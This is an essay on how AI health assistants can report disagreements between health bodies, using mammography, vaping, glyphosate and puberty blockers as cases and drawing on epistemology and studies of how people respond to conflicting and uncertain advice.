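The best argument for following the majority is that several bodies are less likely to be wrong than one. This is true if their mistakes are independent. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each body endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the claim becomes 80% likely. Three independent endorsements multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which makes it 98% likely.

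Suppose two of those three bodies copied the third. Their endorsements add no evidence, so the claim is still 80% likely. If two more bodies investigate independently and both reject it, the odds fall to 4 ÷ 16, or one to four, so the claim has a 20% chance of being true even though three of the five bodies endorse it.

Goldman makes the point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. He shows that once someone knows body X's view, the extra weight of body Y's agreement depends on this ratio:

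probability that Y agrees with X if X is right ÷ probability that Y agrees with X if X is wrong

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence, even if Y sometimes departs from X. Most health bodies are somewhere between copying and full independence. If Y starts from X's review but checks it, Y might agree 95% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong. The ratio is then about 1.6, and Y's agreement raises the probability that the claim is true from 80% to 86%. Agreement from a fully independent body would have raised it to 94%.

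Youth gender medicine is the strongest case against the majority rule, because most of the guidelines there follow the Endocrine Society and WPATH, so a tally mostly counts those two again. The mammogram tally depends on how a joint statement is counted. If the one from the American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging counts as one vote, the tie in the table becomes a three-to-two majority against routine screening at 43.

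The majority verdict on glyphosate deserves more weight, because separate panels examined the tumour counts and reached their own conclusions. But European and American regulators drew on many of the same company studies, so an undetected fault in those studies could mislead them all. Their agreement is therefore better evidence about how to interpret the data than about whether the data are sound.

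*Use of existing systematic reviews for the development of evidence-based vaccination recommendations* recommends a grid showing which studies each review includes. A system could use such a grid to find shared evidence, but it would need a second one to show which guidelines cite one another or have panel members in common.

Shared software could also make health bodies' verdicts less independent. In November 2026 the US Preventive Services Task Force set up a work group on using AI in evidence reviews, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026). If several bodies used the same model to select studies, they could all repeat its mistakes. A chatbot built on that model might then accept those mistakes as the view of independent experts.

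Even independent votes can't settle a recommendation the way they can help settle a fact, because a recommendation also depends on values. If most panels think averting one death is worth 400 false alarms, that judgment reflects their members' values, and a woman may weigh the two differently.

### When a government changes the panel

National bodies deserve more deference than the majority rule gives them. They know what local services offer, they answer to the public, and their verdicts can determine what patients pay. An American who asks whether her mammogram is free needs to know the US panel's grade, even if people disagree with the panel.

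Official standing is a much less useful guide to evidence, because a government can change it without any new study. Canada has replaced its panel, the United States has appointed new members to its panel, and HHS has published its own report on youth gender medicine. A system that always followed the current official body would change its answers each time.

Some of these changes may be improvements, but it is hard to tell from descriptions of them, because supporters and opponents describe the same event differently. HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (2026) presents the September appointments simply as the addition of eight members. The headline of The Cancer Letter's *Kennedy overhauls “too woke” USPSTF with the appointment of eight members* (2026) adds that critics expect them to politicise and commercialise the panel.

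A system could instead check how the panel works, which requires no view on mammograms or any other treatment:

- Did an independent team publish a systematic review before the panel decided?
- Can the public see who changed the panel's text, and what they changed?
- Does the panel publish its members' conflicts of interest and say who withdrew from which decision?
- When a verdict changes, does the panel explain whether the studies, the estimate, the certainty or the weighing changed?

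The evidence from the US panel's meeting on 19 and 20 November 2026 is mixed. AcademyHealth, an association of health services researchers, reports that the panel livestreamed much of the meeting, heard an independent review of lifestyle counselling for heart disease, and asked the right questions about benefit and harm. But some members told the Washington Post that HHS officials had edited the cervical cancer recommendation and removed references to race and ethnicity. Members asked to send the text back for public comment and were told that the changes were editorial. AcademyHealth points out that the public can't judge whether the changes were editorial without seeing both versions.

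On the second day, three outside experts chosen by agency staff spoke for two hours. All three disclosed advisory work for drug companies, and no systematic review accompanied their presentations. HHS says the presentations do not influence the panel's topics or outcomes.

The panel does poorly on conflicts of interest. The Cancer Letter's *Four of eight new USPSTF members allowed to keep financial conflicts* (2026) reported that half of the new members had received waivers. AcademyHealth, citing documents that STAT obtained, later wrote that all 16 members serve under waivers, whereas the panel previously asked candidates to sell investments that posed a conflict. The agency that supports the panel says it will publish non-financial conflicts but not financial ones. *Kennedy & crew's chaos, conflicts of interest, mixed messages* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that three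 new members had to withdraw from the cervical cancer discussion. Withdrawing is the proper response to a conflict, but it leaves fewer people to make the decision.

The system should apply the same questions to verdicts that predate the changes. The old panel explained why it moved mammograms from C to B, which counts in its favour on the last question. If the new panel lowered the grade and openly explained that it gave more weight to false alarms, that should count in its favour too.

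These checks can't detect every kind of capture. Reuters reports that Kennedy dismissed the entire federal vaccine advisory committee in 2025, and *RFK, Jr. is turning his attention to another vital health advisory group* (Kovac, 2026) says the new committee includes vaccination sceptics. A minister could appoint people for their known opinions and then let them follow every procedure. A system could also check whether a panel starts to disagree with independent bodies abroad soon after a government replaces its members. But Sweden and Finland also departed from international guidelines on gender medicine after reviewing the evidence themselves, so such a disagreement justifies a closer look but doesn't prove capture.

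When the signs are mixed, the system can say when each verdict was issued and who was on the panel at the time. For example, it could describe the mammography grade as the US panel's 2024 recommendation, made before Kennedy appointed eight new members. That description stays accurate whatever the new panel decides.

### Deferring one step at a time

A system doesn't have to take a whole verdict from one body. It could defer separately at each step:

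1. Work out the user's question, including the comparator and the outcome she cares about.
2. Find the systematic review that matches it best. Between close matches, prefer the later search and then the wider coverage.
3. Take the estimate, its interval and the certainty rating from that review, with any threshold behind the rating.
4. If two reviews match equally well and disagree, give both results.
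5. Report each recommendation as the judgement of a named body, with its date and main reasons.

The Canadian review suits the 43-year-old because it covers women in their forties. She would learn that, per 1,000 women, ten years of screening averts about 0.3 breast cancer deaths according to trials (low certainty) or 0.9 according to observational studies (very low certainty), and leads to about 370 recalls in which doctors find no cancer. She would then learn that the US panel recommends screening from 40, while the College recommends a discussion. The Canadian panel is gone, but its published estimates remain usable. This is an advantage of relying on the review rather than the official body, since a minister can replace a panel much more easily than alter a published review.

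One objection is that certainty ratings already contain value judgements. The Canadian panel's rating for women in their fifties, for example, depended on its threshold. A system that reported only "low certainty" would present the panel's view of a worthwhile benefit as if it were a fact. Reporting the threshold largely fixes this, because a reader with a different threshold can recognise and set aside a claim like "low certainty that screening averts fewer than 1 death per 1,000". The interval doesn't depend on the threshold.

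Values also shape earlier choices through inductive risk, and reporting a threshold beside the rating does not reveal those choices. Step-by-step deference therefore only partly separates facts from values, but it does so better than repeating a recommendation without numbers.

A deferring system can also pair a panel's recommendation with an estimate the panel didn't mainly rely on. The US panel relied mainly on models in which an earlier start averts 1.3 deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime. If a system put that panel's advice beside the Canadian trial estimate of 0.27 over ten years, the panel would seem to have recommended screening for a much smaller benefit than it expected. The system should give each recommendation with the main figure its panel used, even though this makes the answer longer.

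Choosing the best-matched review is itself a judgement. If a smoker asks whether vaping is harmful, his words fit a comparison with using nothing, but his real alternative is probably smoking, so the system has to guess which comparison he means. Because this guess is about him, he can correct it in his next message, which he couldn't easily do if the system had misread 40 papers.

The method helps least with glyphosate and puberty blockers. IARC's and ECHA's classifications of glyphosate are conclusions about the evidence, so the system can't set them aside as differences in values and has to report both. For puberty blockers, the evidence in the best-matched review has very low certainty, so the estimates offer a parent little help. That leaves the parent with recommendations from bodies that disagree about whether treatment or waiting should be the default. The system would have no evidence-based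 reason to choose one of those bodies, even though doing so would make the answer simpler.

Models may also become better than review teams at reading trials. Deferring to the teams' estimates would then make answers less accurate, and a system should at least point out errors it finds in a review. But the system would still have good reason to attribute recommendations to named bodies, because being good at reading trials isn't enough to decide how many false alarms a woman should accept.

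## Whether naming the disagreement is enough

Deferring one step at a time makes answers long. A system could shorten its answer by saying only that health bodies disagree about mammograms for women in their forties, naming two of them, and suggesting that the woman see her doctor. This answer is easy to defend because it is true, favours no side, and leaves the choice to her.

### Betz's defence of hedging

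In *In defence of the value free ideal*, Betz (2013) argues more generally for such restraint. He holds that hidden moral assumptions in scientific findings threaten people's autonomy, because people rely on those findings in their private decisions. He accepts that Rudner and Douglas would be right if scientists had to accept or reject plain claims, such as "dioxin causes cancer". Like Jeffrey, he denies that they have to, but he doesn't think they must give a probability instead. Scientists can weaken a claim until the evidence clearly supports it, by giving a range, saying that an outcome is possible, or stating a condition. For example, "Screening in the forties isn't worthwhile" contains a value judgement. Scientists can leave that judgement to readers by stating it as a condition that readers can reject: "If one death prevented per 1,000 women is the smallest benefit worth having, the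 trials suggest that screening in the forties falls short."

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Its guidance for authors distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood quantity to one with a full probability distribution, and sets out how precisely to word a finding in each. A health chatbot could do the same by giving numbers for mammograms and saying that the evidence on puberty blockers is too weak to support a useful estimate.

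Douglas objects that hedged statements need value judgements too, since whoever reports a range must judge it accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "coal burns", if necessary by admitting that they don't know. He is probably right that such a claim always exists, but claims usually become less useful as they become safer, and somebody has to decide where to stop. For example, "Experts disagree about mammograms" is about as secure as "coal burns", but it gives a 42-year-old almost no help in deciding whether to have one.

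Betz defends hedged findings, which describe the uncertainty so that people can apply their own attitude to risk. He doesn't defend handing over conflicting evidence and letting the reader decide what to accept, which he treats as a different practice.

Even a well-hedged finding needs some interpretation. Against Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims, and a chatbot would have to as well. Calling 0.27 deaths per 1,000 "a small benefit" makes the figure easier to understand, but "small" is a judgement. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, accepts that values help determine which questions and evidence matter. He suggests that advisers state those values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several packages of advice for different goals.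 For mammograms, one package could suit a woman who most wants to avoid dying of breast cancer, and another a woman who most wants to avoid needless tests.

### What "experts disagree" leaves out

Reporting only that health bodies disagree can hide their agreement on the facts. *Conflictive Uncertainty*, a framework for studying why people dislike conflicting information, defines such information as logically inconsistent statements. By that definition, "vaping is far less harmful than smoking" and "vaping is harmful" don't conflict. A system that told a smoker "experts disagree about whether vaping is harmful" would be wrong, because Public Health England and the WHO both thought it was.

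People also have to guess why the experts disagree. *Why do scientists disagree?* lists incompetence, intentional or unintentional bias, different choices of method, and a world too complex and uncertain for experts to agree about as possible causes. According to *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, people's own knowledge and ability affect how they judge the knowledge and ability of experts. Two women could read the same sentence about mammograms, and one might conclude that a panel is corrupt while the other concludes that the question is hard. Neither would have guessed the main cause, a reasonable difference over how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one death.

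Some users can't act on a disagreement. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that answers from a collection of medical documents. Its developers found 16 cases in which two retrieved passages gave conflicting advice on the same question. One field reference says to repeat emergency contraception if the patient vomits within three hours, while the WHO says two. A nurse whose patient vomits after two and a half hours has to decide whether to repeat the dose, and it would help her to know whether an unnecessary second dose is worse than a missed one. The developers considered preferring the local or newest protocol, showing both passages with their sources, or flagging the conflict, and they call the choice unsolved.

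### When to leave a body out

The choice of which bodies to name can also slant an otherwise accurate answer. Mammograms at 42 look uncontroversial if a system names only the US Preventive Services Task Force and the American College of Radiology, but doubtful if it names only the American College of Physicians and the Canadian panel.

Naming every dissenter would create a different problem, which media researchers call *false balance*. This means presenting two sides as comparable when nearly all the experts are on one of them. Koehler (2016) tested whether exact figures prevent this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* In one experiment, 402 Americans each read a statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of economists agreed with it. For a statement favouring a carbon tax, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed. Some participants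 also read one comment from an economist on each side.

The paired comments made people see less agreement on the two statements that nearly all the economists supported. These participants were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even though the percentages were on the same screen. The comments made little difference on two other statements, which did divide the economists. Three earlier experiments with film reviews found a similar but modest effect. Participants who read the best and worst review of each film distinguished less sharply between acclaimed and mediocre films, even though they knew how many critics had liked each one.

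Adding "most experts agree" to a pair of opposing quotations may therefore not undo the impression that experts are divided. This matters little for mammograms, because the health bodies are divided. It matters more for questions such as whether nicotine vapes help more smokers quit than patches do, where one side has high-certainty evidence. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) describes the same problem in news coverage of climate change, where false balance can lead audiences to doubt a strong consensus.

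Readers may not correct for a critic's lack of expertise. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports an experiment in which a dissenter with relevant expertise lowered belief in a scientific claim only slightly more than a dissenter with unrelated expertise (average belief was 6.37 versus 6.83).

A system can reasonably leave out a dissenting body if all of these are true:

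- The body hasn't reviewed the evidence on the user's question or relied on a review by somebody else.
- Its claim contradicts high-certainty evidence, and it doesn't explain why that evidence is wrong.
- Its position doesn't affect what the user can get or has to pay.
- The user hasn't asked about it.

By this test, a system could ignore a campaign group that denies that vapes help anyone quit smoking and never mentions the trials. It should still mention the WHO, whose position influences national laws. The American Academy of Pediatrics had no systematic review behind its 2018 statement on youth gender medicine, but the statement doesn't contradict high-certainty evidence, because there is none. If a user asks about the discredited link between vaccines and autism, the system should discuss it as a mistake, not as one side of a debate.

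Whether a position deserves a mention doesn't depend on how many supporters it has. One panel that has examined the evidence carefully can deserve a mention even if ten others disagree, especially if those ten copied one another.

### How people respond to conflicting advice

Telling people about disagreement may make them more resistant to health advice that isn't in dispute. Rothman, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information*, ran a three-round experiment with 2,716 people. In the first two rounds, participants read health news and social media posts that either did or didn't contain conflicting claims. In the third, everyone saw advertisements for healthy behaviours that scientists agree on. Those who had read conflicting claims resisted the advertisements more and thought less of the behaviours, although the earlier stories were about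 other subjects. A general backlash against health advice and research seemed to explain the effect.

Later results are less consistent. Jesch (2023), in *Cascade of confusion*, randomly assigned 200 American adults to read about the benefits of e-cigarettes, the risks, both or neither. People who read only about the risks were less confused than the others, including those who read only about the benefits, so conflicting messages can't be the whole explanation for the confusion. In an experiment with 700 people, conflicting messages increased confusion and backlash but only marginally reduced intentions to follow new health advice. In a survey, people who reported seeing more conflicting information were more inclined to follow health recommendations.

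Hiding the conflict can also damage trust if people discover it later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. One version said the vaccine was 60% effective. The other said it was between 50% and 70% effective and explained that the data didn't allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the speaker equally at first. They then learned that the best research put effectiveness nearer 40%. The group that had heard the confident version lost more trust, by about a third of a standard deviation, even though 40% was outside the range in the cautious version too. The confident speaker had also said that the vaccine *would* end restrictions, while the other said it *might*, so the range alone may not explain the difference.

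A woman who hears only the US panel's advice is in a similar position to the people who heard the confident announcement. She can find the College's advice with one search.

The wording of uncertainty also affects how much people trust a number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared numerical ranges with vague statements that a figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers or global warming. Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the vague statement. Across four experiments with 4,249 people, vague statements reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and ranges by 0.15. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in whoever produced the number. A range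 in a live BBC News article, tested on 1,531 readers, didn't significantly reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion with 10,519 people and COVID-19 statistics.

Saying "experts disagree" is more like giving a vague statement than a numerical range. If the results of the experiments on ranges carry over to disagreements between health bodies, which none of them tested, an AI system would lose less trust by giving the bodies' numbers than by saying only that they differ.

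Numbers don't help everybody, though. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes small focus groups in which women saw a graph of how much mammograms reduce breast cancer deaths. The graph's confidence interval confused less educated women and reduced their trust in the information, while more educated women generally wanted patients to see the interval. An answer therefore needs to explain its figures in plain words.

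Explanation seems to help too. In an experiment with 1,604 American adults, *Sustaining positive perceptions of science in the face of conflicting health information* (2023) tested three short messages about how scientific discovery works. Each message made people less inclined to argue against the science in the conflicting health stories they read next. The messages were about science in general, so explaining why two particular panels disagree might work better or worse.

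### What recent models do

Models often give firm advice where a guideline doesn't. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested models on Australian clinical policy, including five immunisation questions on which the guideline gives no definite instruction. When they weren't shown the guideline, models gave a definite instruction in 115 of 140 answers (82%). The test paired each of these questions with a settled one, so a model that always hedged would not have scored well. Models got both right in only 23 of the 140 pairs. Five questions about vaccines are a narrow sample, but the result resembles the earlier finding that models overlook real disagreements between documents.

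Asking the same model again is unlikely to reveal a disagreement. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave difficult cases to a panel of physicians and repeatedly to several models. On the median case, the physicians were about as divided as a 72 to 28 vote. Each model gave nearly the same decision every time, and the variation in its decisions was almost unrelated to how much the physicians disagreed. A woman who asks a chatbot about mammograms three times and gets the same answer could easily conclude that the medical question is settled.

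Access to the guidelines can help an AI system explain why health bodies disagree. *ARCagent* (2026) describes a system that retrieves guidance on ME/CFS, also known as chronic fatigue syndrome. Without retrieval, the model Grok-4.20 presented graded exercise as an established treatment and didn't mention that Britain's 2021 guideline prohibits it. When asked about cognitive behavioural therapy for the same illness, the retrieval system named the British and German bodies that disagree and explained that the German one had appraised a major trial differently. This answer gives a cause for the disagreement, which "experts disagree" does not. These are single examples, so they don't show how often either system succeeds.

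### Three answers to a woman of 42

Suppose an American woman of 42, at average risk of breast cancer, asks whether she should have a mammogram. A system could give her one verdict:

> Yes. At 42, you should have a mammogram every two years. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends this for women at average risk from age 40 to 74.

The second sentence presents one panel's weighing of benefits and harms as a fact about what she should do. The third is true. The answer is badly incomplete because it omits that another respected body would leave the choice to her, and that she has more than a one-in-three chance of a false alarm over ten years. But it is easy to use, and if she has no strong feelings and just wants to be told what to do, she can book an appointment today.

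The second answer reports only the disagreement:

> Experts disagree about this. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40. The American College of Physicians advises doctors to discuss the benefits and harms with women in their forties. You may want to talk to your doctor.

Every sentence in the answer is true, but she can't tell whether the experts disagree about how large the benefit is, whether it exists, or something else. The answer is also less neutral than it looks, because talking to a doctor is the College's own recommendation. It may also only pass the choice to her doctor, and in the 2016 survey of American doctors, 81% recommended screening at her age.

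The third answer adds the cause, the numbers and what would tip the choice:

> Health bodies mostly agree that mammograms in your forties prevent a few deaths from breast cancer and cause many false alarms. They give different advice mainly because they weigh the two differently. Suppose 10,000 women have regular mammograms from 40 to 49. According to a 2024 Canadian review, trials suggest this prevents about 3 deaths over the ten years, and observational studies suggest about 9. Both figures are uncertain. About 3,700 women have to go back for more images and turn out not to have cancer, and about 550 of them have a biopsy. Some of those false alarms would happen anyway if you started at 50. About 20 women get treatment for a cancer that would never have troubled them. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended a mammogram every two years from age 40. It relied on models in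 which starting at 40 instead of 50 prevents about 13 deaths per 10,000 women over their lifetimes. In 2026 the American College of Physicians advised doctors to discuss the choice with women in their forties and screen those who want it. If you would accept a false alarm for a small chance of avoiding death from breast cancer, the Task Force's advice suits you. If false alarms would trouble you more, you could wait until 50, when the College recommends starting routine mammograms. This assumes you have no symptoms, no previous breast cancer and no known high-risk gene variant.

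This answer is the most useful of the three if a woman wants to decide for herself, and the least useful if she doesn't. It makes more claims than the others, so it could be wrong in more places, and "few" and "small" are still judgements. It leaves out the radiologists and the American Cancer Society, though the higher estimate of 9 deaths represents the kind of evidence they rely on.

One could object that the third answer requires too much of her. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that laypeople are badly placed to settle disputes between experts, partly because they tend to overestimate how well they understand complex subjects. But she only has to judge how much a false alarm would bother her, which she knows better than any panel, and not whether the trials or the observational studies are right. The objection is stronger for glyphosate, where the experts disagree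 about the evidence itself. A gardener can't settle that disagreement, though he can decide whether to wear gloves or pull weeds by hand.

### What a sufficient answer contains

Naming the disagreement is enough if the user asked only whether health bodies agree. If she is trying to make a decision, she should be able to answer five questions after reading the reply:

1. What do the bodies agree on?
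2. Do they disagree about the facts, about how certain the facts are, or about what to do?
3. How large are the likely benefits and harms, and how sure is anyone of them?
4. Which of her own circumstances or preferences would favour one recommendation over another?
5. What can she do next?

The second answer to the 42-year-old helps with only the last of these. Researchers could test this by randomly giving each woman one of the three answers, then asking her the five questions and measuring how much she trusts health advice in general. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust as large as the one in the vaccine experiment, they would need about 136 women per answer.

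### The same approach for vaping and puberty blockers

When an English smoker asks whether vaping would help him quit, the answer should mention the disagreement near the end. It should start with the strongest evidence, Cochrane's finding that nicotine vapes help more people quit than patches do, and give the quit rates. It should then say that vaping is much less harmful than smoking, but only if he switches completely. After that, one sentence can give the WHO's advice to use other methods and the reason for it. The choice may depend on whether he minds staying dependent on nicotine. The answer to a 15-year-old who has never smoked doesn't need to mention a disagreement, because both bodies would tell her not to start vaping.

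When an American parent asks about puberty blockers for a 14-year-old, an AI system can't give them a table of benefits and harms because nobody has reliable figures for one. The bodies that graded the research mostly agree that it is weak, so the answer should start with that agreement and explain that the research is weak because most of the studies had no comparable untreated group. It should then say that the bodies disagree about what to do until there is better evidence, and explain what Sweden and the Endocrine Society each give more weight to.

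*Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* points out that uncertain information needn't leave people undecided. Someone who hears that a drug has a 10% to 70% chance of relieving chronic pain may still be quite sure they want it. That is less reassuring here because it is also uncertain whether puberty blockers do more good than harm. The answer can still list what a specialist would consider, such as how far puberty has progressed, how long the distress has lasted, other difficulties, and how the adolescent feels about having children. It should also say whether the treatment is legal and available where the family lives. A sentence matching preferences to advice, like the one about false alarms, would be too simple for a decision that an adolescent, a parent and a doctor have to make together.

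### Length, direct advice and the system's own view

The long answer about mammograms takes about a minute to read, which is too much for some users. A short one can still include the cause:

> Health bodies disagree about mammograms at 42 because they give different weight to the few deaths prevented and the many false alarms. The US panel would have you start now, while the College of Physicians would let you decide. Do you want the numbers?

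This is shorter than the answer that reported only the disagreement, so lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving out the cause.

Some users will reply, "Just tell me what to do." Repeating that experts disagree would be unhelpful. The system could ask a woman how much a false alarm would bother her, and then say which recommendation fits her answer. If she doesn't want to answer, it could suggest the US panel's advice as a default, and explain that it chose this advice because it is the official recommendation where she lives and her insurer has to cover the mammogram. Any default favours one side, since the bodies differ mainly over what should happen to women with no strong view, but she can see the reason for this one and reject it.

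Whether the system should add its own view depends on whether the question is about facts or values. It should correct factual errors, such as the claim that the Cass Review discarded 98% of the evidence, and show how anyone can check. It has much less reason to volunteer an opinion on how many false alarms are worth one prevented death. Doctors disagree about such questions, so their patients hear a range of opinions, but a model that gives nearly the same answer every time would push everyone who asks in one direction. If a user insists on an opinion, the system could give one after the numbers and say that it is a value judgement the user is free to reject.

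The nurse in Zanzibar, however, has little time to weigh two protocols, and her patient's treatment shouldn't depend on which passage a model happens to use. Developers should agree with local clinicians in advance on which protocol the assistant will follow, and have it mention the other one briefly.
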